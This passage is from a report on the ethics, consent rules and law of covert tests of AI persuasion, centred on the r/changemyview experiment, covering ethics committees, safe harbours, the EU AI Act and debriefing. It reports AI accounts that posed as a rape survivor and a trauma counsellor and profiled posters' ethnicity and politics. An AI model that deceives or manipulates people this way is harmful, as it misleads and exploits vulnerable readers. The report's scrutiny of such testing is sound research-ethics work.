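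Estimating harm is useful, but a committee cannot decide from an estimate alone whether the knowledge is worth the damage. If it lists the damage to trust as "unknown", it cannot conclude that the benefits are greater. It can still compare designs, since a test in 20 threads without false identities should do less damage than one in 1,000 threads with them. If the remaining risk falls mainly on a community, the committee also needs to hear from its members or moderators, who are better placed to judge what their trust is worth.

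## Getting approval from an ethics committee and the community

An ethics committee decides whether a study on people may go ahead, and whether it may do so without their consent. American committees work under the Common Rule. *Protection of Human Subjects* sets out the rule in full on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A committee has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no ties to the institution. It can approve a plan, demand changes or reject it. University officials can block a study the committee has approved but cannot approve one it has rejected.

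### What the committee weighs

The committee has to find that the risks to subjects are as small as a sound design allows and reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also checks that researchers choose subjects fairly, protect their privacy and add safeguards for vulnerable people.

A committee can apply all of this correctly and still miss much of what is at stake in a covert persuasion test. It weighs risks to subjects, and a forum's loss of trust does not clearly count as one. Under the Common Rule, committees are also not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk, although they do count the importance of that knowledge in the study's favour. A committee could therefore credit a study for revealing how AI manipulates people and ignore the chance that a propagandist will copy the method.

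The regulation's own example for this restriction is a study's effect on public policy. The restriction is reasonable, because without it a committee could block research just because it disliked the likely findings. But it also means that ethics approval is no evidence that a result is safe to publish.

### Waiving consent

A committee can waive informed consent if a study meets five conditions. SACHRP, the panel that advises the US health department on research ethics, wrote in 2013 that committees "struggle to interpret whether and how the criteria should be applied", referring to the version of the conditions then in force.

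The table shows how the conditions would apply if a federally funded American university had proposed the r/changemyview experiment. It covers the experiment as the researchers ran it and a smaller version with comments in 138 threads, no profiling and no claims about the writer's life.

| Condition | Experiment as run | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| The research involves no more than minimal risk to subjects | Probably fails, because of the invented survivors and counsellors | Arguably passes |
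| The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver | Passes only if the question has to be about unsuspecting people | Same |
| If the research uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use it in another form | Unclear, because the posts were public but the guessed traits were not | Probably does not apply |
| The waiver will not harm subjects' rights and welfare | Probably fails | Depends on the forum's ban on undisclosed AI |
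| Subjects get further information afterwards, whenever appropriate | Weak, because the researchers left it to the moderators to tell members | Passes if the tester contacts each target |

Minimal risk means that harm is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says she thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the experiment out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. But plenty of people do share them on Reddit. A better reason is that a reader who has been abused might rely on advice or sympathy from someone who does not exist.

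More generally, comparing a study's risks with those of daily life lets researchers impose greater risks on people online as online life gets worse. Bots already post on Reddit, for example, so a tester could argue that being deceived by one is an ordinary risk. The method of Rid and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares a study only with risks that people already accept, and members of a forum that bans undisclosed AI have not accepted this one.

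Testers can meet the practicability condition too easily, because they write the research question. A study with full consent can't show how unsuspecting members respond to AI accounts, so the committee should make the tester explain why the question has to be about unsuspecting people. *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, Brigham Young University's guidance for its own researchers, requires investigators to show that the alternatives are inadequate.

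The condition on private information offers little protection against profiling. Under the Common Rule, information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing them, or that what they disclosed for a specific purpose would stay confidential. Posts on an open forum hardly fit that definition. But the profiling on r/changemyview produced guesses about posters' ethnicity and politics, which some of them had presumably never mentioned. The Common Rule covers researchers who "generate" identifiable private information, but it is unclear whether a guess based on public posts counts.

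For the smaller version, the hardest condition to meet is the one on rights and welfare. Members had joined a forum whose rules promised they would not be arguing with undisclosed AI. A committee might treat this as a forum rule with no bearing on anyone's rights, or as a protection that members relied on and the test would remove. If the moderators agreed to an exception, the committee would have a firmer basis for approval.

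A committee can also approve a consent process that leaves out some details, such as the purpose of the study. The same five conditions apply as for waiving consent altogether, and researchers must still give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. A tester who hides one fact from volunteers therefore faces at least as many legal requirements as one who hides the whole study, although hiding one fact is usually more respectful. Committees can correct for this by asking everyone who applies for a full waiver to explain why a partial one would not work.

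### The exemption for harmless experiments

Some studies are exempt from most of the Common Rule. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" on adults, such as having them play an online game or solve puzzles in a noisy room. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.

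Participants must agree beforehand to take part. If the study will deceive them about its nature or purpose, they must also agree to that, after being told that the researchers will mislead them or leave them unaware of something. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) explains the exemption on the grounds that the risk is low and prior agreement respects people's autonomy, so committee review would add little protection.

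A covert test cannot qualify for an exemption that requires participants' agreement. It also cannot use the exemption for observing public behaviour, which covers only research limited to observation, interviews, surveys and educational tests, because posting an argument to change someone's mind is none of these.

Persuasion studies with volunteers can qualify for this exemption. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues seems to fit well, since the shoppers had agreed in advance to studies involving deception and made their choices in a short session. Kalla's experiment is a harder case because the concealed persuasion lasted eight weeks, whereas a worked example from UC Santa Barbara (2019) treats a computer-game session in a 75-minute study as brief. The boards that judged Kalla's study exempt may have relied on another category.

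### Rules for psychologists and computer researchers

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010), which reproduces the code adopted in 2002 with later amendments, has a separate standard on deception. A draft revision (2024) would allow deception only if honest methods cannot achieve the value of the research. It would forbid deception whenever severe emotional distress is reasonably foreseeable, however valuable the study. Psychologists would have to explain the deception immediately after collecting the data, if not sooner, and let participants withdraw their data.

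The r/changemyview experiment would have had trouble meeting any part of this standard. The invented identities were unnecessary, and a false story of rape could foreseeably distress a reader who had survived rape. The researchers did not tell forum members about the experiment until weeks after data collection ended.

The draft is also stricter about profiling than the Common Rule. Psychologists would have to avoid using old social media posts for sensitive research if the writers had not consented and could not reasonably have expected that use. But the code binds only APA members and psychologists whose employers or licensing boards have adopted it. Because the Zurich researchers are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether a professional code applied to any of them.

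For research on computer systems, the usual reference is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind the Common Rule: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and increasing benefit) and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for the results. Researchers are supposed to identify everyone their work could affect, including people who only depend on the system. That clearly includes the Linux maintainers who reviewed the faulty patches, whether or not they were "human subjects".

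The Menlo Report was written mainly for security research, where hiding a study from the people in it can be easier to defend. Sen and colleagues discuss honeypots, which are decoy computers that researchers leave exposed to watch how criminals attack them. Asking the attackers for consent would end the study, and the research protects other people from them. A tester who runs AI accounts on a forum has a weaker claim to this justification, because a covert persuasion test approaches people who have done nothing wrong, whereas a honeypot waits for people who are already looking for something to attack.

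### Tests that no committee controls

The Common Rule applies to research that a US federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. It usually doesn't cover experiments that a company pays for itself, which is why Facebook had no obligation to follow it. A company can appoint its own committee, as Google DeepMind did, but then it chooses who reviews its work. Independent testers often have no committee. The APA draft would require psychologists without a committee to follow standards comparable to those of committee-approved studies, but it doesn't specify who would check that they do.

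An independent tester without an ethics committee could pay a commercial one to review the study. The Common Rule allows institutions to rely on committees run by other organisations. A paid committee has a reason to keep its clients happy, so the tester should publish the committee's name, its full decision and any conditions it set.

Research can also escape review because a human subject is defined as a living person *about whom* the researcher obtains information. This wording helps explain how the Minnesota and Princeton boards could decide that those studies were about code review and websites rather than people. This argument is harder to make for a persuasion test, because a change of mind is information about a person. But a tester who measured only how quickly a forum removes AI accounts could say that the study was about moderation, even though the accounts would still be deceiving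 members.

Even where a committee exists, its opinion may not be binding. The Zurich committee advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules, and they ignored the advice. Switzerland's cantonal ethics commissions do have legal powers under the Human Research Act, but that law covers research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, so studies of how arguments change opinions normally fall outside it. An American committee reviewing the same study under the Common Rule could have refused approval, and could have suspended the study if the researchers departed from the plan. The researchers would also have needed approval before switching to personalised replies, because the rule allows unapproved changes only to remove an immediate hazard.

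A committee with full legal powers may still not understand the test. Sen and colleagues argue that many committees lack the technical knowledge to review such studies, and may be too cautious or not critical enough. A committee under the Common Rule can invite outside specialists, who cannot vote. A forum moderator would be an obvious choice.

An ethics committee can read every question in a survey beforehand, but for an AI persuasion test it can read only the model's instructions, and the model may do things nobody instructed it to do. Hurst admits she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim.

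The tester can help by running the system on old forum posts, without publishing anything, and giving the committee a random sample of the drafts. If the drafts had adopted identities as often as the archived r/changemyview comments did, a committee that read ten of them would have had a better than 99% chance of seeing an example. Rarer problems need larger samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that appears in one draft out of a hundred, the committee would have to read about 300, which would take a tedious day but is a reasonable request. The tester should repeat the exercise if the developer updates the model during the study.

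### Changes since 2025

None of the main American rules appears to have changed in response to the Reddit experiment. The Common Rule's text on eCFR, current to 4 June 2026, has the same consent conditions as the version that took general effect in January 2019. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) reports that the US health department has listed a forthcoming rule that would change the Common Rule as part of a drive for deregulation. Gill, who opposes the plan, describes it as redefining "undue influence" over vulnerable subjects. It is too early to know whether the new rule would affect waivers for covert tests.

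The APA revision is also unfinished. Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that 66 groups had commented on the draft and that a new version would follow. The programme for the association's August 2026 convention, American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, still listed a session on the "current draft". The most relevant change is that the Zurich committee says it intends to coordinate with online communities before approving experiments on them.

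### The comparison with medical challenge trials

In challenge trials, doctors infect healthy volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine or study how an infection develops. In 2025, Sen and colleagues proposed the name "social challenge studies" for research that deliberately exposes people or communities to social risks, such as deception, loss of privacy or disruption of a group. Covert AI persuasion tests fit this definition, as do some studies of misinformation and software security.

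In a medical challenge trial, researchers screen the volunteers, usually choosing healthy young adults, and give them the smallest dose that will answer the question. They watch the volunteers closely, isolate any who are infectious and have treatment ready. Sen and colleagues want social researchers to take similar care over how many messages each person sees, how emotional the messages are and how far they might spread. Researchers would also have to document why simulations, existing data or smaller pilot studies were not good enough.

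The comparison with medical challenge trials is useful because it requires researchers to justify and control exposure. But those trials depend on informed consent. Volunteers who agree to catch malaria know what they will be exposed to, can ask questions and can leave the study, though they may have to stay in the clinic while infectious. People targeted by a covert test don't know about it, so they can't ask questions or choose to leave. Sen and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has worked out what a "healthy" forum would be or how much AI argument it can tolerate. The medical model therefore gives more guidance on how to run a test with volunteers than on whether to test people who haven't volunteered.

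When individual consent is impossible, Sen and colleagues recommend getting approval from the community, for example from the platform, its administrators or the forum's moderators. They do not think this replaces the researcher's other duties. Hurst goes further and treats the moderators' permission as a requirement. She cites an older principle, developed for rural communities, that researchers need the consent of a community's authority. The principle also applies to schools, so a researcher who wants to study pupils asks the school first.

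### Community consultation in emergency medicine

Emergency medicine offers a closer precedent for research without consent. A patient who is unconscious after a cardiac arrest cannot agree to join a trial, and there may be no time to find a relative. A 1996 rule from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers emergency trials with more than minimal risk. The FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) covers only minimal-risk trials.

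Under the emergency rule, patients must be in a life-threatening situation, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must have a prospect of directly benefiting the patient. Before the trial starts, the researchers consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and where the patients will come from, and publicly announce the plan and its risks. They publish the results afterwards. Some trials have let people opt out in advance by wearing a bracelet.

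The consultation lets the ethics committee learn how local people see the risks, and it lets those people object before anyone is affected. It does not count as consent, and the community has no formal veto. A tester of AI manipulation could consult a community for the same two reasons. The Zurich committee might have judged the experiment differently if it had known how much r/changemyview's members valued arguing with human beings.

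However, the precedent gives covert persuasion tests only limited support. An emergency trial may save a patient's life, whereas the targets of a persuasion test gain little or nothing from it. Public notice also does not affect the results of an emergency trial, since an unconscious patient responds to a drug the same way whether or not the hospital advertised the study. But forum members who read a notice about AI accounts may start to doubt every comment.

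### Who can speak for a forum

Moderators are the natural people to ask for a community's approval. They know the members, enforce the rules and deal with the consequences if a study goes wrong. But their authority is weaker than a school's. A school is legally responsible for its pupils, and parents usually have a say too. Moderators are volunteers, often unelected, and many readers could not name one.

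Their permission can therefore cover some parts of a test but not others:

| Moderators can | Moderators cannot |
|---|---|
| Refuse to host the test | Give informed consent for individual members |
| Grant an exception to the forum's rule against undisclosed AI | Waive members' privacy rights or other legal rights |
| Rule out topics, tactics and busy periods | Make a high-risk test acceptable |
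| Stop the test early | Permit accounts to impersonate groups outside the forum |
| Help to plan the announcement afterwards | Speak for the company that runs the platform |

A platform's permission is separate from its community's. Sen and colleagues mention platforms, administrators and moderators together, as if approval from any of them might be enough, but their interests differ. A company might welcome a study of AI persuasion that a forum's volunteer moderators would consider a betrayal. The company can authorise the accounts, but it is poorly placed to judge how much a particular community values its trust.

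Moderators may also disagree with each other or have their own interests. If the test would show how well they detect AI accounts, they are partly its subjects. Where secrecy allows, the tester should ask the whole team to decide, and record who agreed and on what terms. The APA draft suggests useful points to settle with a community in advance: who approves the proposal, who owns the data, and how much say members have in decisions and in sharing the results.

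### Asking without spoiling the test

The tester can tell moderators about the test without revealing it to the targets. One or two moderators can be given the account names, the dates and a way to stop the test immediately. They then leave decisions about the accounts to colleagues who do not know which accounts are part of the test. The Indiana phishing study had a similar arrangement with the IT offices. A written agreement should allow the informed moderators to reveal the test at once if they think someone is in danger.

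Consulting members is harder, but it can be done in general terms, months before the test. The moderators could ask members what kinds of research the forum should allow and whether any of it may involve undisclosed AI. They could then post a standing notice that approved studies may take place during the coming year and offer an opt-out list that the tester's software checks before replying to anyone. This would give members a say and let anyone who saw the notice avoid becoming a target.

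The tester can measure how much such a notice would distort the results without exposing anyone to AI. If the notice makes members suspect each other, they should award fewer deltas to ordinary human comments, and those awards are public. On r/changemyview, detecting a fall from the human baseline of 2.7% to 2% would take roughly 7,300 replies before the notice and as many after it, at the usual error rates. Other events could affect the rate at the same time, so a similar forum without a notice would make a useful comparison. If the rate barely changed, the claim that openness ruins the experiment would be much weaker.

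Recruiting a panel would preserve even more consent. The moderators could invite regular posters to agree that a study may mislead them within the next year about who is replying. The AI accounts would then argue only with those people. The panel would need to write roughly 138 posts to allow a comparison between the AI and human members. Panel members might be more trusting or more alert than average, and other members would still read the exchanges. But every target would have authorised the deception, so the moderators' permission would only need to cover the effects on everyone else.

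### Would communities always refuse?

Nobody seems to have collected figures on how often online communities refuse to host AI that deceives their members. Researchers who don't ask for permission can argue that every forum would refuse and the research would end, but they would be guessing. The moderators of r/changemyview had helped with earlier studies, and a proposal without profiling or invented trauma would have been easier to accept than the study that researchers carried out there. If a forum refuses, researchers can ask which part of the design is the problem, change it, or try another forum.

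The forums that agree will not represent all forums. Their members may be more interested in AI or more confident that they can spot it, so the results may not apply elsewhere. This is a real limitation, but covert studies share it because their researchers also pick forums for convenience. If every forum refused even a careful design, that would be strong evidence that people regard the harm as serious, so the chance of refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

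A better argument against giving communities a veto is that some could use it to block research into their own wrongdoing. Economists study discrimination by sending employers invented job applications under different names and comparing the replies. They do not ask permission, because an employer who discriminates could refuse. Similarly, the operators of a forum that promotes a fraudulent investment should not be able to block research into how the forum manipulates visitors.

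This argument works when the people with the veto are the ones under investigation, but not for an ordinary debating forum, whose members are involved only because the tester needs someone to persuade. They face the risk, and the study is not meant to expose any wrongdoing by them, so their moderators' refusal should be final. If the test would show that the company running the platform fails to detect AI manipulation, the company has an obvious interest in preventing the test. Its refusal should therefore carry less moral weight than the moderators', whatever action its terms of service and the law allow it to take against the tester.

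## Legal protection and bug bounties for testers

A tester with approval from an ethics committee and a forum's moderators can still face a lawsuit. Security researchers reduce this risk by relying on safe harbours, in which an organisation promises not to take legal action against testers who follow stated rules. An organisation can make this promise only for itself, so someone who tests one company's model on another company's platform may need a promise from each. Neither company can give up the rights of the people who interact with the model.

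### What a safe harbour promises

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, as saying the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

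HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 to fill the gap (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also promises to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls.

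Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour in their programme settings, and a badge then appears on the programme's page. HackerOne's older safe harbour, for conventional software, is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version does not change which systems a programme covers, so a company can display the badge even if its programme excludes the model a tester wants to study.

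HackerOne advises that a company and a researcher should try to agree on whether the researcher acted in good faith, rather than the company deciding alone. If they can't agree, they should look to common best practice in security research. The company can't withdraw protection retroactively, although clear evidence of bad faith would mean that the protection never applied. HackerOne also advises researchers to ask before they do anything borderline. This is sensible for anyone planning a covert persuasion test, because security research has little established practice on manipulating strangers that could settle a dispute afterwards.

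Companies can also write their own terms. In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester is acting in good faith, a practice HackerOne advises against.

### The limits of a developer's permission

HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research requires work "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". IBM's safe harbour (2025) has almost the same condition but also covers harm to IBM. AI research has a separate text, which adopting companies display on their programme pages. HackerOne's guidance does not repeat the condition for AI research, so a tester needs to check that text before relying on it.

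Someone who prompts a model in private can easily meet such a condition, but a tester who sets out to manipulate strangers probably can't, because the test is designed to deceive them. A tester who used accurate arguments and no invented identities in a covert test would have a better case, but would still be misleading people about who was writing to them.

Anthropic also tells testers not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. It wrote this rule for flaws in its code and infrastructure, and its bounty excludes problems with what its models say. The rule would still be a good one for manipulation testing, because it would allow a covert test only where neither transcripts nor tests on volunteers could prove the flaw.

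Anthropic also forbids testers from revealing a flaw to anyone else until it confirms in writing that they may. This rule protects software users while the company prepares a repair, but in a covert persuasion test it could stop the tester from telling the targets what had happened to them. The tester should therefore agree on an exception with Anthropic before starting.

A developer can authorise only the use of its own model. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all approved the use of their models on r/changemyview, Reddit could still have made its legal demands, and the forum's members would still not have consented to take part.

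A platform can offer its own safe harbour. GitHub grants bounty researchers a limited exemption from its site policies. It may also pass details of a report to an affected third party, but only after that party promises not to sue the researcher. This can work when the third party is a software supplier with a legal department, but no platform could collect such promises from everyone who reads a forum.

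### Social engineering and authorised phishing tests

Social engineering means tricking a person into giving up information or access. It is the closest thing in security to a manipulation test, and bug bounties commonly exclude it. Anthropic pays no rewards for it and forbids testers to try it on the company's employees, contractors or representatives. One likely reason is that bounties are open to anyone, so a company that paid for successful phishing could have hundreds of strangers deceiving its staff at once, with no way to tell them from criminals.

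Companies run phishing tests on their staff under an agreement with a particular tester. The employer can approve the messages, set the dates and warn the security team. The test is still covert for the employees, who don't know when a message will come.

An employer has some standing to agree to a phishing test on its employees' behalf because it owns the accounts, has to protect them, and suffers much of the damage if an employee falls for a real attack. It can also explain the test to everyone afterwards. But the employer's agreement is not informed consent from each employee, and staff may find it hard to object to something their manager has approved. A careful employer would therefore use the results to improve training and would not punish the people who clicked.

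A forum's operator has no such relationship with its members. An employer's authority would not extend to every kind of persuasion either. An employer could reasonably approve a test in which an AI system poses as a supplier and asks the accounts department to change bank details, but not one that tries to change how the accountants vote, because their political opinions are none of the employer's business.

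The bank-details test would be a realistic field test of AI manipulation, and an organisation responsible for the people involved could stop it. Testers would learn little from it about political argument on a forum, but they could use it to study fraud, one of the main reasons to worry about AI manipulation, without approaching the public.

### What a bounty for manipulation could reward

The usual bounty terms would create bad incentives if a company applied them to manipulation. Anthropic, for example, asks for a working proof of concept and pays only the first person to report a flaw. Asking for proof would encourage testers to use a model to manipulate real people, because a manipulated person is the most convincing proof. Paying only the first reporter would also penalise anyone who waited months for an ethics committee's approval.

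| Evidence | Should a bounty pay for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and transcripts that show manipulative tactics, with their frequency over repeated runs | Yes | The developer can reproduce the result without involving anyone |
| A way around a safeguard against manipulation | Yes | The tester can demonstrate it in private |
| A study with volunteers | Through a grant agreed beforehand | Payment should not depend on finding a large effect |
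| A test on people who did not consent | No | The money would reward exposing them |

Paying for private demonstrations would modestly extend what companies already do. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes bounties for flaws in its classifiers, the software that screens for harmful content, while users report other safety problems by email. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposed that the US Defense Department's AI bounties cover unsafe model behaviour as well as security flaws.

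A developer that offers a bounty for transcripts could end up paying for hundreds of clumsy attempts to guilt-trip users that would persuade nobody. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model that uses more manipulative tactics does not always have more effect on people. The developer could reduce this problem by testing the most worrying submissions on paid volunteers, at its own expense and with ethics review.

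A developer can instead commission testers individually. OpenAI vets applicants for a network of outside testers and chooses whom to call on, according to CyberScoop. Selecting testers this way makes it easier to require ethics approval before anyone contacts the public. It also lets the company decide who examines its products, which is a serious drawback if the aim is independent evidence.

A developer that refuses to pay a bounty for findings from covert tests should still accept reports of them. Otherwise the flaw goes unfixed, and the people tested were exposed to risk without any benefit.

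### Platform terms and data protection

A developer's safe harbour leaves the platform free to enforce its own terms. Klyman and colleagues note that researchers who study social media can face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and under Section 1201 of US copyright law, which restricts bypassing technical locks. The platform's more obvious complaint against a covert tester would be that they broke its rules on bots or false identities, since posting through ordinary accounts doesn't involve breaking into anything.

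Profiling raises a separate problem under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which generally forbids processing special categories of personal data without explicit consent or another listed justification. These categories include ethnicity and political opinions, both of which the r/changemyview researchers had a model guess. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that information can fall into these categories even if it reveals such a trait only indirectly.

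One justification covers facts that people have plainly made public themselves. A poster who has never mentioned their ethnicity has not made it public, even if a model can guess it from a hundred public comments. Another covers processing that is necessary for scientific research, but only under a law that provides safeguards. It is hard to argue that profiling is necessary when the sample is too small to show whether it makes any difference, as it was on r/changemyview.

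The EU's AI Act does not relax these rules for persuasion tests. Amendments in 2026 allowed more organisations to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but profiling someone to persuade them is a different purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 141* also distinguishes consent to take part in a real-world AI test from consent to the use of personal data, so a volunteer who agrees to the test has not automatically agreed to the profiling.

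### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act bans the use of AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

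The ban applies only when all its conditions are met, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*. The r/changemyview accounts used deception, but it would be hard to prove that changing someone's mind in a debate caused them significant harm. A test in which a fake doctor talked people out of medical treatment would come much closer to meeting the conditions. The tester's good intentions would not be a complete defence, because the ban also covers distorting effects that nobody intended.

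The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, which includes the last weeks of the Reddit experiment. According to a European Commission report, the rules for enforcing it were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. The Act can also apply to testers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, and a tester on a public forum can't reliably keep European readers out.

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, both applicable from 2 December, but did not change the wording of the manipulation ban. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban on child abuse material should not stop legitimate tests of whether a system complies, where national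 law provides a defence. Article 5 has no similar exception for testing manipulation, so testers must rely on the Act's general exclusions for research.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* gives the text of these exclusions. The scientific exclusion covers AI systems and models that someone has built and put into use only for scientific research. The pre-release exclusion covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. In the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, research into people's responses to deceptive AI is an example of work that the scientific exclusion permits.

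A covert tester would prefer the scientific exclusion, because only the pre-release exclusion limits real-world testing. Whether the scientific exclusion applies may depend on how the tester built the system. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) explains that a model combined with other components, such as a user interface, counts as an AI system. The r/changemyview researchers could therefore argue that their software for profiling posters and choosing replies was a system built only for research. But the models inside it were general-purpose products, and according to the Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, AI systems not built only for research remain under the Act even when researchers use them.

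It is also unclear what counts as real-world testing. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes it as temporary testing outside the laboratory to gather data and verify that a system conforms to the rules. An academic who only wants to measure persuasion might argue that their experiment does not fit this description. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word, so a tester should get legal advice rather than assume that calling the work "research" exempts it.

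The Act allows providers to test systems it classes as high-risk in real-world conditions. The provider submits a plan to a national authority, and some countries treat the plan as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants can withdraw at any time and must give informed consent, with an exception to consent only for law enforcement. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's output, which would be difficult to guarantee if the test changed someone's beliefs. The manipulation ban still applies to approved tests, so approval does not permit a covert persuasion test.

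### Does weak protection deter useful research?

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Companies often prohibited the tests that safety researchers wanted to run, or suspended people who reported flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre says that researchers fear losing their accounts and hurting their chances of being hired by these companies. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour in an open letter.

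This is good evidence that researchers feel at risk, but it does not show how many studies they abandoned. It also predates HackerOne's AI safe harbour, which may have helped at companies that adopted it.

Klyman and colleagues reject the objection that protecting more tests would create more danger. They argue that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that a safe harbour protects only research that follows strict rules. Their argument is persuasive when a researcher probes a model in private, but it does not work for a covert persuasion test, because the test itself can harm people whether or not an adversary learns of the flaw.

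Weak protection may also deter careful researchers more than covert ones. Even a careful study with volunteers may require making a model manipulate people, which can break the developer's terms, and researchers who work under their own names could lose access to the model. The r/changemyview researchers, who kept their names secret, went ahead with no apparent safe harbour. Developers could protect private testing and studies with informed consent while refusing to protect covert tests. Careful researchers would then have less to fear, and anyone planning to experiment on strangers would find it harder to claim they had no lawful alternative.

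## Telling the people who were tested on

The targets of a covert test still believe they were talking to an ordinary member of the forum, and a company's promise not to sue does not help them. The tester owes them a debriefing, which means revealing the test, correcting any false belief it left, offering to remove their data and giving them someone to contact. In a laboratory this takes a few minutes, because the participant is still in the room. A covert tester may have hundreds of targets, may know them only by their usernames, and cannot list the bystanders who read the exchange.

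### The four parts of a debriefing

To reveal the test, the tester messages the target, names the accounts used, explains that an AI system wrote the comments, and says what the study was trying to change and who approved it. A tester who profiled the target should also admit this and offer to show them the profile. The tester needs only a username to send this message, and trying to discover the target's real name would be a further intrusion.

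Notifying a large number of people is easier than it seems, because software that can write to strangers in 1,061 threads can write to them again and name the thread where each person encountered an AI account. The tester should also notify people whose data it discarded, since the accounts wrote to them too.

Bystanders have to learn about the test from the page. The tester can edit a notice into the top of each AI comment, where anyone who opens the thread later will see it. It is best to do this before the platform bans the accounts, because afterwards the platform and the moderators may be the only ones who can add a notice.

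To correct false beliefs, the tester has to tell people what was false as well as that an AI was involved. Someone who sympathised with the invented rape survivor on r/changemyview needs to know that no such person existed, and someone who read a wrong statistic needs the right one. The tester should log every false statement during the test and send each target corrections for the ones they read. If the AI argued for an opinion, the tester should correct the false claims behind it but not argue for the opposite opinion, because that would be a second attempt to persuade someone who had not agreed to the first.

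The tester has to keep a record linking each result to a username so that people can withdraw their data. The tester should store that record separately and destroy it after a stated deadline. A reply from the same account is enough to verify a withdrawal request. The tester should send the debriefing before the analysis, because a person's data can't be removed from an average that has already been published. Withdrawals can bias the results if the people who were most persuaded are also the most annoyed, and so more likely to withdraw. In the Indiana phishing study, seven requests among about 1,700 people made little difference, but a hundred might have, so testers should report how many people withdrew.

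Targets need one contact who can answer questions and another, outside the research team, who can take complaints. Researchers who fear harassment can use a shared address, as long as it is in their institution's name.

A debriefing message looks a lot like a scam, because it comes from a stranger who says the recipient has been deceived and invites a reply. The tester can make it more credible by asking for no personal details and by telling recipients where to find the same statement on the university's website and on the forum.

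### Choosing a channel

| Channel | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private message | Targets who still use the account | Bystanders, and targets who ignore messages | Looks like a scam |
| Notice in the thread | Anyone who opens the thread afterwards | Earlier readers who never return | Shows everyone who was deceived |
| General post by the tester | Regular members, and often journalists | Occasional visitors | Does not tell people whether they were targets |
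| Notice through moderators | Members who trust the moderators | Occasional visitors | Leaves volunteers to deal with the anger |

A tester needs a private message to tell a particular person what happened to them, and a notice in the thread to have much chance of reaching later readers. A careful tester would use both, along with a general post for everyone else. All three should go out on the same day, because the first people to receive a message will talk about it and the rest will otherwise hear a garbled version.

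The tester should write and sign the general post, a job that the r/changemyview researchers left to the moderators. The moderators should see the text in advance and can pin the post to the top of the forum.

A notice in the thread can embarrass the poster, because labeling an AI comment that earned a delta shows everyone whose mind the AI changed. The notice should describe the account that wrote the comment without mentioning the poster, and the moderators could let the poster decide whether the delta stays.

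### Does correction work?

People can keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fakes and gave them made-up feedback on how well they had done. Even after the researchers explained that the feedback was false, people who had been told they did well still rated their ability more highly than people who had been told they did badly. Observers who had watched both the task and the debriefing kept their false impressions too. This is probably because people think up their own reasons for a result and still believe those reasons after learning that the result was fake.

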